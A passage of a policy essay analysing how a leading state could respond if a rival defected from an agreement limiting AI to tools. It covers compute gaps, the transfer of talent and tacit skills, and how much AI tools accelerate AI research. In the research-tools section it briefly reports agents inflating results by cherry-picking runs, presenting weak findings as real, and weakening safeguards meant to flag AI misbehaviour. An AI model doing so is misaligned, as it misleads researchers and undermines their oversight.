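A delay of 27 months is nearly four times the observed gap. But the calculation assumes that the follower's compute stays fixed, when in fact everybody has been buying chips. Suppose the leader has *R* times the follower's compute, requirements fall by a factor of *e* each year, and both sides' compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the requirement has fallen to 1/*e*^*t* of what the leader used, and the follower's compute has grown to *g*^*t*/*R* of it. Setting the two equal gives

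delay in years = ln *R* / ln(*e* × *g*)

The table shows the result in months for a tenfold advantage. It uses two growth rates from Epoch AI, 2.6 for compute capacity and 5 for the training compute of leading language models.

| Yearly growth in both sides' compute | Requirements halve every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47 | 27 | 17 |
| 2.6-fold | 18 | 14 | 11 |
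| 5-fold | 13 | 10 | 8 |

With realistic growth, a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of 8 to 18 months. The observed seven months is a little below that range, so Abiri's figures don't show that compute is unimportant. When compute and methods both improve this quickly, a state with a tenth of the compute is only about a year behind.

Copying and rented chips probably explain much of the remaining difference. Renting gave Chinese developers more compute than China itself contains. The calculation also depends on copying, because a follower benefits from falling requirements only if it learns the better methods, and it learns many of them from the leader's papers, released models and former employees. Abiri attributes the convergence largely to these channels and to cheaper training. If the leader kept its methods secret, the follower would have to discover more of them itself, and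 the delay would be longer than the formula gives.

Limits on both compute and copying may have contributed to the delays of late 2026. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the late release of GLM-5.5 partly on better safeguards against distillation, which would matter little if Chinese developers didn't depend on copying. Moonshot expects its release schedule to slip, which it wouldn't if compute were unimportant. But Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If that is true, the company has made up for part of its chip shortage with better methods.

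There is also evidence that developers can waste compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was initially trained on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect it was built without the better methods other developers were using. A leader with ten times the chips but mediocre methods could lose much of its advantage.

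Abiri's argument about export controls is weaker. He cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies which found that controls hadn't reduced innovation at the affected firms, which spent more on research and filed more patents. But a lagging state's ability to train an agent depends on how many good chips its factories can produce, not on patents, and Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

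### What a compliant leader keeps in reserve

A tools-only agreement might well limit compute, and the leader would obey the limits while a defector ignored them. The leader's spare compute would then depend on what the agreement restricts.

Aguirre's caps apply to single systems, so a leader could comply and still keep nearly all its computing power in reserve. It could keep Colossus 2 intact, for example, as long as it used the site for many smaller jobs. On the same assumptions as before, if it then withdrew from the agreement, it could complete a run of 10^27 operations, the size of Aguirre's training cap, in about 26 days. A defector with one site like Horinger would need about a year.

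A limit on the number of chips would leave the leader much less. Suppose each state may own 100,000, and the lagging state secretly acquires another 100,000. When the leader finds out, it has half as many chips as its rival, however far ahead it was when it signed. It would then have to make or buy more chips and house them. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, earlier buildings on the Horinger campus took about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to roughly full operation. Limits on the links between chips would have an intermediate effect. The leader would still own the chips and the buildings, but would have to replace hardware before it could train anything large.

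A ban on new chips for both sides would help the leader in one respect, by prolonging its advantage in compute. Without growth in compute, a tenfold advantage is worth 27 months (the first row of the table) instead of 10 to 14. If the agreement also slowed research into better training methods, the advantage would last even longer.

The leader also needs a reason to keep so many chips. Tools like AlphaFold would never justify the cost of Colossus 2, since a site that size could train ESM3 in under an hour. Restricted general models with hundreds of millions of users would justify it, because answering all those users takes a lot of compute. The leader therefore has so many chips because of the same customers who tie them up. A leader whose economy ran on small, efficient tools might let its largest data centres close, unless its government paid to keep them ready.

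A lagging state would probably ask for an end to export controls on chips before it signed the agreement, and could fairly say that it needed the chips for tools. If the leader agreed and its advantage in computing power fell from tenfold to threefold, the 27 months would shrink to 13.

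## Do the leader's researchers and know-how carry over?

A lagging state can bargain for more chips, but it also needs people who know how to use them. If the leader's tools are restricted general models, most of its researchers could easily move to an agent project, because they already train large models. Specialists in purpose-built tools would have more to learn. The gap between the United States and China is much smaller in researchers than in chips.

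### Skills that tools and agents share

Anyone who trains a large model, whether it is narrow or general, has to keep many chips working on one job, collect and clean the data, write low-level programs that make the chips run fast, and test the result. Tools for medicine or submarine detection also require knowledge of the science in those fields, which helps little in building a general agent. Developers of agents have to train them on long tasks, work out which of perhaps hundreds of steps led to success, and notice when the model scores well without doing the task.

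The table shows where people practise each skill and which parts of it they mostly have to learn by doing. The entries are judgements based on published training reports, not measurements.

| Skill | Purpose-built tools | Restricted general models | General agents | Hard to learn from papers and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large-scale training | Usually on a small scale | Yes | Yes | Working out why a run is going wrong |
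| Data engineering | In one field | Yes | Yes | Which mixtures of data failed, and why |
| Chip-level programming | Some | Yes | Yes | Getting good speed from an unfamiliar chip |
| Evaluation | In one field | Yes | Yes | Which test results to distrust |
| Domain science | Yes | Sometimes | Little | Laboratory and field experience |
| Training on long tasks | No | Sometimes | Yes | Building graders that a model can't cheat |

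Papers and code cover many of the designs, training algorithms and settings. They contain much less about failures, although DeepSeek has described a few of its own. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much of their compute on experiments, and the limited information about failures may be one reason. Some experiments test new ideas, but others are probably attempts to get published methods to work.

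Skill in chip-level programming takes years to build. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) attributes Nvidia's dominance in AI training to software that engineers have tuned for neural networks over many years, not to better hardware. By 2024, researchers had only recently managed large-scale training on chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, and they had found it very difficult. A state that has to switch to domestic chips must rebuild much of this skill.

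Small projects only partly prepare a team for large ones. Suppose a chip fails once every five years on average. A run on 128 chips then loses one about every two weeks, and engineers can simply restart the run. A run on 100,000 chips loses one about every 26 minutes, so the engineers need software that finds the broken chip and continues the run without it. A team that has only trained models like AlphaFold has probably never had to solve that problem.

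### Where AI researchers train and work

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the 223 people behind DeepSeek's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201 of them in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications. Of these, 111 (55 percent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Only 49 had ever had an American affiliation, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States. China could evidently staff a leading AI developer mostly with people it had trained.

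The individual histories are less reliable than the totals because matching by name can confuse different people. Zegart and Johnston place some DeepSeek authors at American hospitals. They also list Wenfeng Liang, the name of DeepSeek's founder, among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but published profiles of the founder describe a career spent in China. Such mistakes add foreign affiliations, so the share who never left China may be even higher. But the catalogue also omits time abroad that produced no publications.

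The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update covers seven papers and 356 authors. The share with wholly Chinese careers hardly changed, at 53.5 percent (145 of 271). Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. A longer stay in the United States didn't make people more likely to remain there.

DeepSeek's core team is better evidence on whether skills carry over. As of 2025, 31 people had worked on all five papers, and as of 2026, 31 people had worked on all seven. If both counts are right, the same 31 people have contributed to every generation of the company's models. Four of them were the only core contributors to its 2024 coding model and were later among the 18 core contributors to R1. For these researchers, experience with a tool carried over to a general reasoning model. But a coding model is usually a restricted general model, so their careers don't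 show that a team of protein modellers could do the same.

Broader counts of leading AI researchers show China catching up with the United States and then overtaking it:

| Count | Working in the United States | Working in China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paulson Institute, 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| Paulson Institute, 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| Carnegie China, 2022 | 46.4% | 27.1% |
| Carnegie China, 2025 | 34.2% | 40.6% |

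The Paulson figures, which cover authors at the AI conference NeurIPS, come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The Carnegie figures come from *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* (The Information). The two counts for 2022 differ, so the change from 2019 to 2025 is approximate.

China has gained mainly by keeping its graduates, and few of the Chinese researchers already in the United States have left. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, nearly 70 percent of researchers with a first degree from China were working in China in 2025. The figure in the 2019 sample was 37 percent. China has had less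 success in attracting foreigners, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way.

Even a few researchers can spread a lot of know-how when they move. One of the ten who went to China, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot. More recently, Yao Shunyu, a leading OpenAI researcher, moved to the Chinese company Tencent, according to KrASIA.

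These counts measure success at publishing, not skill in building agents. They probably overstate China's position, because the leading American companies publish little of their research.

A lead in people may also matter less than it once did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues run Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies competing to build advanced AI. In a review of 43 games held between 2020 and 2024, they explain that the game at first gave researchers a central role. In 2019 top researchers were concentrated at DeepMind, whose breakthroughs attracted more of them. Strong competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic then appeared, and compute became a dominant reason a few companies stayed ahead. This is the organisers' reading of the industry, and the games don't test it, but it fits the recent record, in which China has overtaken the United States in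 published researchers but remains behind in models and chips.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best researchers still prefer to join whoever is making the most exciting advances. A secret project to build general agents could offer exciting work, but it couldn't advertise that work or let its staff publish. A government might have to assign people to the project, and some of the best researchers might try to avoid it.

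Political tension could also slow the spread of know-how between countries. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. Li thinks the "tacit layer", the knowledge that people pass on by working together, will stop moving.

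### How unpractised skills fade

The best-known argument that a technology can be lost in this way concerns nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, from tacit knowledge, which they can't fully express that way. For example, most people can ride a bicycle but can't explain how, so children learn by trying. Tacit knowledge disappears if people stop using it and teach nobody else, while explicit knowledge survives in libraries. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on both, so if states stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, they would partly have to reinvent the weapons.

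Some of their evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, whose founders knew the basic physics but badly underestimated the work that remained. In *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the argument, MacKenzie recounts that Robert Oppenheimer expected three experienced people and about as many younger ones to solve the theoretical problems. Within three years, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. Its physicists struggled with implosion, in which explosives crush the core of the bomb, until a British specialist, Geoffrey Taylor, gave them an intuitive feel for how the material would flow.

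Later designers had powerful computer models but still relied on judgement. In interviews with nearly 50 current and former staff of weapons laboratories, MacKenzie and Spinardi heard that the models left out important physics. A prediction counted as pretty good if the explosion came within 25 percent of it. Only a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced designers, according to the two researchers' newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

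The article also describes how hard it was to copy the atomic bomb. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were excellent and had Stalin's full support, yet they took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Part of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country the war had devastated. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, even though British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

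MacKenzie and Spinardi accept some limits to their argument. Earlier programmes show later ones roughly how hard the task is. Useful skills can come from related work, such as civilian nuclear power, and a state might find a simpler way to make a crude weapon.

### What years of compliance would do to each side

A leader that kept to a tools-only agreement would slowly lose the people who had trained agents. Suppose a 31-person core team lost a tenth of its remaining members each year and replaced none of them. After five years 18 would remain, and after ten years 11, all of them out of practice.

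How much skill the leader lost would depend on the kind of tools it made. If it worked on restricted general models, its staff would stay practiced in large-scale training, data engineering, chip-level programming and evaluation, much as running civilian reactors preserves some nuclear skills. They would mainly lose skill in training models on long tasks. A leader that made only purpose-built tools would also forget how to run very large training jobs. Either kind of leader could store its old agents and their code, if the agreement allowed it, but new staff couldn't learn from the code alone why their predecessors had made each choice.

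The lagging state would have no new agents to copy and no new papers about them, so it would have to learn from its own experiments. But the leader's researchers would be losing their know-how in the meantime. If the lagging state kept its project secret for several years, its team could become better at building agents than the leader's, even with fewer chips.

The lagging state's starting point also matters. DeepSeek and Moonshot have already built reasoning models and agents, so China would begin with experienced people, and if it defected soon after the agreement, their skills would still be fresh. A state with no such companies would have to start from old papers and released models. It would at least know that agents were possible and roughly what they cost to train, which the first developers didn't know.

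### Why AI skills may be easier to recover

The nuclear comparison probably exaggerates how quickly and completely AI skills would disappear. Building a bomb from a design still requires someone who can cast the explosives without cracks or bubbles, whereas a training program can be copied exactly and will behave in much the same way on the same chips.

AI researchers also get far better feedback than nuclear weapons designers. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed couldn't put instruments where they most wanted to measure, because the bomb would then not work, and they could run few tests. An AI researcher can record almost anything that happens inside a model during training, and can try an idea on a small model in hours. People who have lost a skill can therefore relearn much of it by trial and error. Skills needed for the largest training runs are an exception, because those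 runs are so expensive that even leading developers get few chances to practise.

AI systems also contain some of the know-how. In the 1990s MacKenzie called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into AI. Neural networks partly avoid this barrier by learning from examples, without anyone stating the rules. A coding assistant trained on public software has learned from thousands of programmers' fixes to broken training code, and both states could keep using such assistants under a tools-only agreement. But the best examples are in developers' private records, which include logs of failed runs, discussions of what went wrong, and the changes that fixed it. A leader that trained an assistant on its own records could preserve much of its experience without passing it on to a rival.

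The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have learned these skills in about two years. Both started in 2023, and by 2025 DeepSeek had released R1 and Moonshot had released Kimi K2. They had plenty of help from a steady supply of new papers and models, and from recruits with experience elsewhere. A defector working years into an agreement would have less of this help and might well take longer. A leader that brought back people who had built agents before would probably need less than two years to recover the skills, especially if its engineers had kept training large models in the meantime.

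## How much do AI tools speed up the building of general agents?

A leader that returned to building general agents could draw on AI tools as well as its engineers' experience. The time saved would depend on which parts of the work the tools can do. The largest measured gains come from coding agents, but these are close to general agents, so a tools-only agreement might forbid them.

### Which parts of the work a tool could do

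Epoch AI has divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A simpler division into five parts is enough to compare the two kinds of tool. The entries are judgements about what each kind could plausibly do.

| Part of the work | Purpose-built tools | Restricted general models | What stays slow |
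| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas | Search among options that people have defined | Suggest methods, summarise papers | Judging which ideas deserve months of work |
| Code | Find faster versions of short routines | Write and debug most ordinary code | Unusual code that must run fast on many chips |
| Experiments | Choose settings to try next | Set up runs and watch for problems | Waiting for chips to finish |
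| Chip and system efficiency | Lay out circuits, schedule jobs | Rewrite low-level programs | Manufacturing new chips |
| Data | Simulate a field and check answers | Write practice tasks, play users, grade attempts | Measurements and expert judgement |

Purpose-built tools can help with every part of building general agents, but only with small, well-defined pieces of each part. Restricted general models can do much more, because most of the work is done in code and text. The development services Drexler described would eventually have covered every part listed in the table.

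### Why the slow parts set a ceiling

Suppose a share *p* of a project's time goes to work that a tool makes *s* times faster, and the rest goes at its old speed. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − *p* and the accelerated part takes *p*/*s*. So

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The work that a tool doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. A tool that makes 40 percent of the work ten times faster speeds up the whole project only about 1.6-fold. If it makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster, the project speeds up about 3.6-fold.

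| Share of the work accelerated | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

Making a fast tool even faster adds little to the overall speed-up. In the first row, going from ten times as fast to instant raises the overall speed-up only from 1.56 to 1.67. Extending the tool to more of the work helps far more.

Waiting for experiments is the hardest part to shorten. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests for AI research agents, offers a sample task on training small language models in which each run takes 18,432 hours on one H100 chip. However quickly somebody wrote the code, a run would still take 12 days on 64 chips or 18 hours on 1,024. The limit on how much AI tools can speed up the work therefore depends on how many chips a developer can spare.

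A tool therefore helps a state less if it is short of chips. If a project needs 40 days of coding and 60 days of experiments, a tool that makes coding ten times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 64, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. With half the chips, the experiments take 120 days and the tool cuts the total from 160 days to 124, a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

The formula is too simple. Researchers often write code while earlier experiments are running, in which case faster coding may save no time. But a good tool can help them choose better experiments or get the same answer from a smaller model. A tool that makes the chips more productive directly shortens the wait for results, so even efficiency savings that look small deserve attention.

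### AlphaEvolve

The best-documented savings of this kind come from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer provides instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator, which is code that scores new versions. AlphaEvolve takes earlier versions from its database and uses language models to change them. The evaluator scores the results, the best correct programs go back into the database, and the cycle repeats.

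Google DeepMind (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in Gemini. The routine that does these multiplications became 23 percent faster, but Gemini's training time fell by only 1 percent. By the formula above, the routine must have taken about 5 percent of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which, according to Google Cloud, recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

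Both savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but they would hardly affect a race. Together they are equivalent to about 1.7 percent more compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months and both states' compute grows 2.6-fold a year, 1.7 percent more compute gives a lead of about three days.

That estimate leaves out engineers' time and anything AlphaEvolve has found since. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It also found better rules for deciding which data a computer should keep in fast memory, in two days rather than the months such work had taken people.

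AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator, though, so it suits problems where a program can score every attempt. Writing one can be a lot of work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a new approach to training agents is worth pursuing.

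### Chip layout

Google's AlphaChip is a purpose-built tool that uses reinforcement learning to place large blocks of circuitry on a chip. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it produced layouts in under six hours that were at least as good as those that human experts took months to make. Researchers dispute how good the tool is.

*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) tried to reproduce the method and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, usually did as well or better. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) replied that the critics hadn't first trained the system on other chips, gave it much less compute and stopped its training too early. *Nature* investigated the original paper and let it stand with an addendum. Google says it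 has used AlphaChip on several generations of its AI chips, which is decent evidence that the tool works. But Google's chip designs are secret, so outsiders can't check whether the best alternative would have done equally well on them.

Layout is one stage of designing a chip, and a factory then has to make it, so a new chip takes years to go from design to use. Even if Google is right, a better layout tool would do little in a contest that lasts a year or two, though it could strengthen a leader's position in the long run.

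### Coding assistants

A 2025 trial found that AI coding assistants slowed experienced programmers down. METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

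METR began a follow-up with newer tools later that year. Programmers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, but both estimates were consistent with no effect. The true savings were probably larger, because many participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and the trial therefore missed some of the work where AI helped most. METR considered the results unreliable for this reason and changed the design.

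These programmers were maintaining large projects they knew well, where an AI assistant helps less than it does with new code. The tools have also improved a great deal. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, add that models' abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. The most lasting finding of the first trial may be how badly people judged their own speed, since most other evidence on AI and research relies partly on self-reports from users or developers.

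### Coding agents at OpenAI

Coding agents carry out whole tasks, whereas the assistants in METR's first trial mostly helped with individual steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday its human researchers put in. Each researcher was also writing more code and running more experiments, though OpenAI notes that researchers had more compute too. Agents had become so good at troubleshooting that one team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' work.

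In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) added estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help. The success rates in the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last column is a rough calculation that assumes checking an agent's work takes a sixth of the time a person would need to do the task, and that after a failure the person has to do the whole task.

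| Research task | Success without help | Implied speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours for a person, March | 23% | 1.07 |
| Two to four hours, October | 46% | 1.42 |
| Four to eight hours, March | 13% | 0.96 |
| Four to eight hours, October | 35% | 1.22 |
| Watching training runs for problems, August to October | 79% | 2.65 |
| Writing code that runs and serves models, August to October | 25% | 1.09 |

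On these assumptions, an agent that succeeds less than a sixth of the time takes more time than it saves. Something like that may have happened in METR's first trial. Agents improved quickly between March and October, but even in October they were too unreliable for anything like a tenfold speed-up. They were also best at watching training runs, which saves people's time but shortens the runs only when an agent catches a failure early.

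The calculation probably understates the benefit, because a failed attempt can still contain useful work and a short hint can make it succeed. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise in success may not be due to better models alone.

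A survey in the November report allows a different estimate. The median researcher would give up 30 percent of their team's compute, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the agents. If losing both would reduce a team's output by about 35 percent, and each cut alone reduces output as much as losing the agents, then each cut must leave about 81 percent of the output (0.806 × 0.806 ≈ 0.65). The agents would then make a team about 1.24 times as productive. This estimate relies on answers to a hypothetical question, and such impressions can be very wrong, as METR's programmers showed.

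Both estimates suggest that coding agents sped up OpenAI's research by roughly a quarter in the autumn of 2026, and by much less a few months earlier. Usage of the agents is growing much faster than this speedup. Valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily usage rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of the increase reflects more expensive models, and nobody knows how much research each extra dollar of usage produces.

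Google DeepMind's assessment of its own models also suggests a limited effect so far. The company's safety rules set thresholds for AI that automates or greatly accelerates machine-learning research. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists neither threshold as reached.

### Research without a ready-made score

Agents do best when a program can score their work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several such tests in which agents beat human experts, including one on speeding up the training of a model the size of GPT-2. It then reports how agents did on research without this kind of score.

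The researchers found two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use, and chips for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They rejected both of the agent's papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the money for model use unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

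Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways, so the software around the model was probably not the main problem.

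Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test with a clearer score. Two models had to invent a post-training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. In that method, called SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, and 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

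Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A researcher who relied on such agents would have to check everything they reported, which would reduce the speed-up.

Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. In late 2026, a lagging state could have used agents for some of the work of turning published papers into a working system, but it would still have needed people who could tell a bad idea from a bad implementation.

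AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. That prediction has held up well, although SDPO shows that carrying out an idea can be hard too. So for now, research agents make experienced people more productive without replacing them, and a state with better researchers should get more out of the same agents.

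### Which research tools would an agreement permit?

How much of Google's savings came from AI tools depends on how a tool is defined. AlphaEvolve and its predecessor, AlphaTensor, both looked for faster ways to multiply matrices. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaTensor as a specialised neural network that learned by reinforcement learning, while AlphaEvolve uses a general language model such as Gemini, with knowledge from its original training. An agreement that permitted only purpose-built tools would allow AlphaTensor and AlphaChip but forbid AlphaEvolve.

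An agreement that also permitted restricted general models would probably allow AlphaEvolve, because its software confines the language model to proposing changes to a program. OpenAI's coding agents are harder to classify, because they work for hours on their own, run experiments and interpret the results, and the underlying model can do many other jobs. A negotiator could reasonably call one a restricted tool because it only does AI research, or a general agent because AI research involves many different kinds of work.

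The table compares three possible rules. The speed-ups are rough guesses based on the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

| Rule | What the leader could use | Speed-up of its AI research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding agents permitted | Everything OpenAI used in 2026 | About 1.25, and rising |
| General models may propose code but not run projects | Coding assistants, AlphaEvolve | Between 1 and 1.25 |
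| Purpose-built tools only | AlphaTensor, AlphaChip | Barely above 1 |

Under the strictest rule, the leader would keep what the forbidden systems had already produced. A faster multiplication routine is ordinary code, and it would stay fast if Google switched AlphaEvolve off. The same is true of training software that coding agents have written or repaired.

A partial ban might also slow the leader less than expected. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its strongest models, the Astra class, to more secure systems. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2 percent, but researchers used most of the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures measure how busy the chips were, not how much the researchers learned. Still, a leader told to stop using one class of research agent would probably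 switch to the next best.

The middle rule would be hard to enforce, because a single setting may turn a model that suggests changes into one that makes them. An inspector would need to see records of how engineers used the model, which the leader has good reasons to keep secret.

A leader that complies with the agreement isn't building a general agent, so its research tools would help it build one only after it discovered a defection and responded. A leader already using coding agents could put them to work on the new project the same day. One that had kept only assistants would have to let them act on their own and then train them to do it reliably. A leader limited to purpose-built tools would have to bring back stored models, if the agreement had let it keep any, or start with people writing the code by hand.

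### Would a defector gain more?

A defector could ignore these restrictions from the first day. Its early agents could write code, build practice tasks and grade attempts for the next generation of agents. They could also make up for staff that a secret project can't recruit openly, without the risk that staff would leave the country or talk to journalists. With agents as useful as OpenAI's seem to have been in late 2026, the project would do about 15 months of ordinary research in a year.

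That is a modest gain, but it could grow as the agents improve. If they did 80 percent of the work ten times faster, the project would complete nearly 43 months of research in a year. A leader still obeying a strict agreement could lose a large head start before it noticed.

The defector would probably gain less from its agents than a leader would from the same agents. Faster coding is worth less to a state that is short of chips, and the agents also need chips to run. At OpenAI's list prices, giving 1,000 researchers $2,400 of agent use on each of 250 working days would cost $600 million a year. A state with its own models would pay less, but it would have to run the agents on chips it could otherwise use for experiments.

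The agents could also mislead a small team that had no time to check their work. Epoch AI's agents inflated their results, and OpenAI reported in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag AI misbehaviour. A secret project would have fewer people to catch such problems and no outside researchers to ask.

The defector's advantage in research tools lasts only until the leader responds. The leader can then use general agents too, and it will usually have more chips and better base models to run them on. A stricter agreement on research tools makes this temporary advantage larger. But if the agreement permits coding agents, the leader can respond faster, and both states are already close to having a general agent.

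## What happened to leaders in narrow AI when general models arrived?

No state has had to turn a lead in AI tools into a lead in general agents, but several companies have faced a similar problem. In 2016 the most admired AI systems recognised faces or played Go. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, investors and governments turned to general language models, and the leaders in narrow AI had to follow. China's face-recognition companies mostly fell behind. Google, which had led in playing games and predicting protein structures, twice fell behind and caught up. Other factors may have affected both cases, but chips and staff seem to have carried over to general models better than specialised data did.

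### China's lead in face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition. In November 2018 Chinese developers held the top five places on one of its leaderboards, according to TechNode's *全球权威人脸识别竞赛成绩公布,中国人工智能算法继续领跑世界* (2018). Yitu, a Shanghai start-up, came first and second, SenseTime third and fourth, and the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology fifth. Megvii came eighth. Xinhua's *Chinese AI teams win big in global facial recognition competition* (2018) reported that this was Yitu's third win in a row.

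*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, a NIST report from the same month, shows a narrower lead. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) evaluated 127 algorithms, some of them on searches of a database of 12 million people. Microsoft did best at ranking candidates for a human investigator to check, putting the right person first in all but 0.45 percent of searches. When the software had to decide alone and could raise a false alarm in only one of every thousand searches for people who weren't in the database, SIAT missed 10.7 percent of matches, Yitu 12.4 percent and Microsoft 15.8 percent. Some companies that sold face recognition didn't enter.

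An earlier change in technology had helped these companies. The Japanese company NEC had the most accurate algorithm in 2013. Developers then replaced the old methods with deep neural networks, and by 2018 the best algorithm missed about a twentieth as many matches. By then, at least 28 developers had algorithms more accurate than NEC's from 2013. SenseTime was not founded until 2014.

### How much the police data helped

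The Chinese companies also had data that competitors could not easily get, because police forces that hired them often gave them access to surveillance video. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested whether this video helped companies make products for other customers. They identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to official records of new software.

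The study classed a company's first police contract as data-rich if the area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median. It compared 387 companies with data-rich first contracts and 532 with data-poor ones, before and after the contracts began. Because both groups had police contracts, the comparison removes much of the effect of the money and reputation that any such contract brings.

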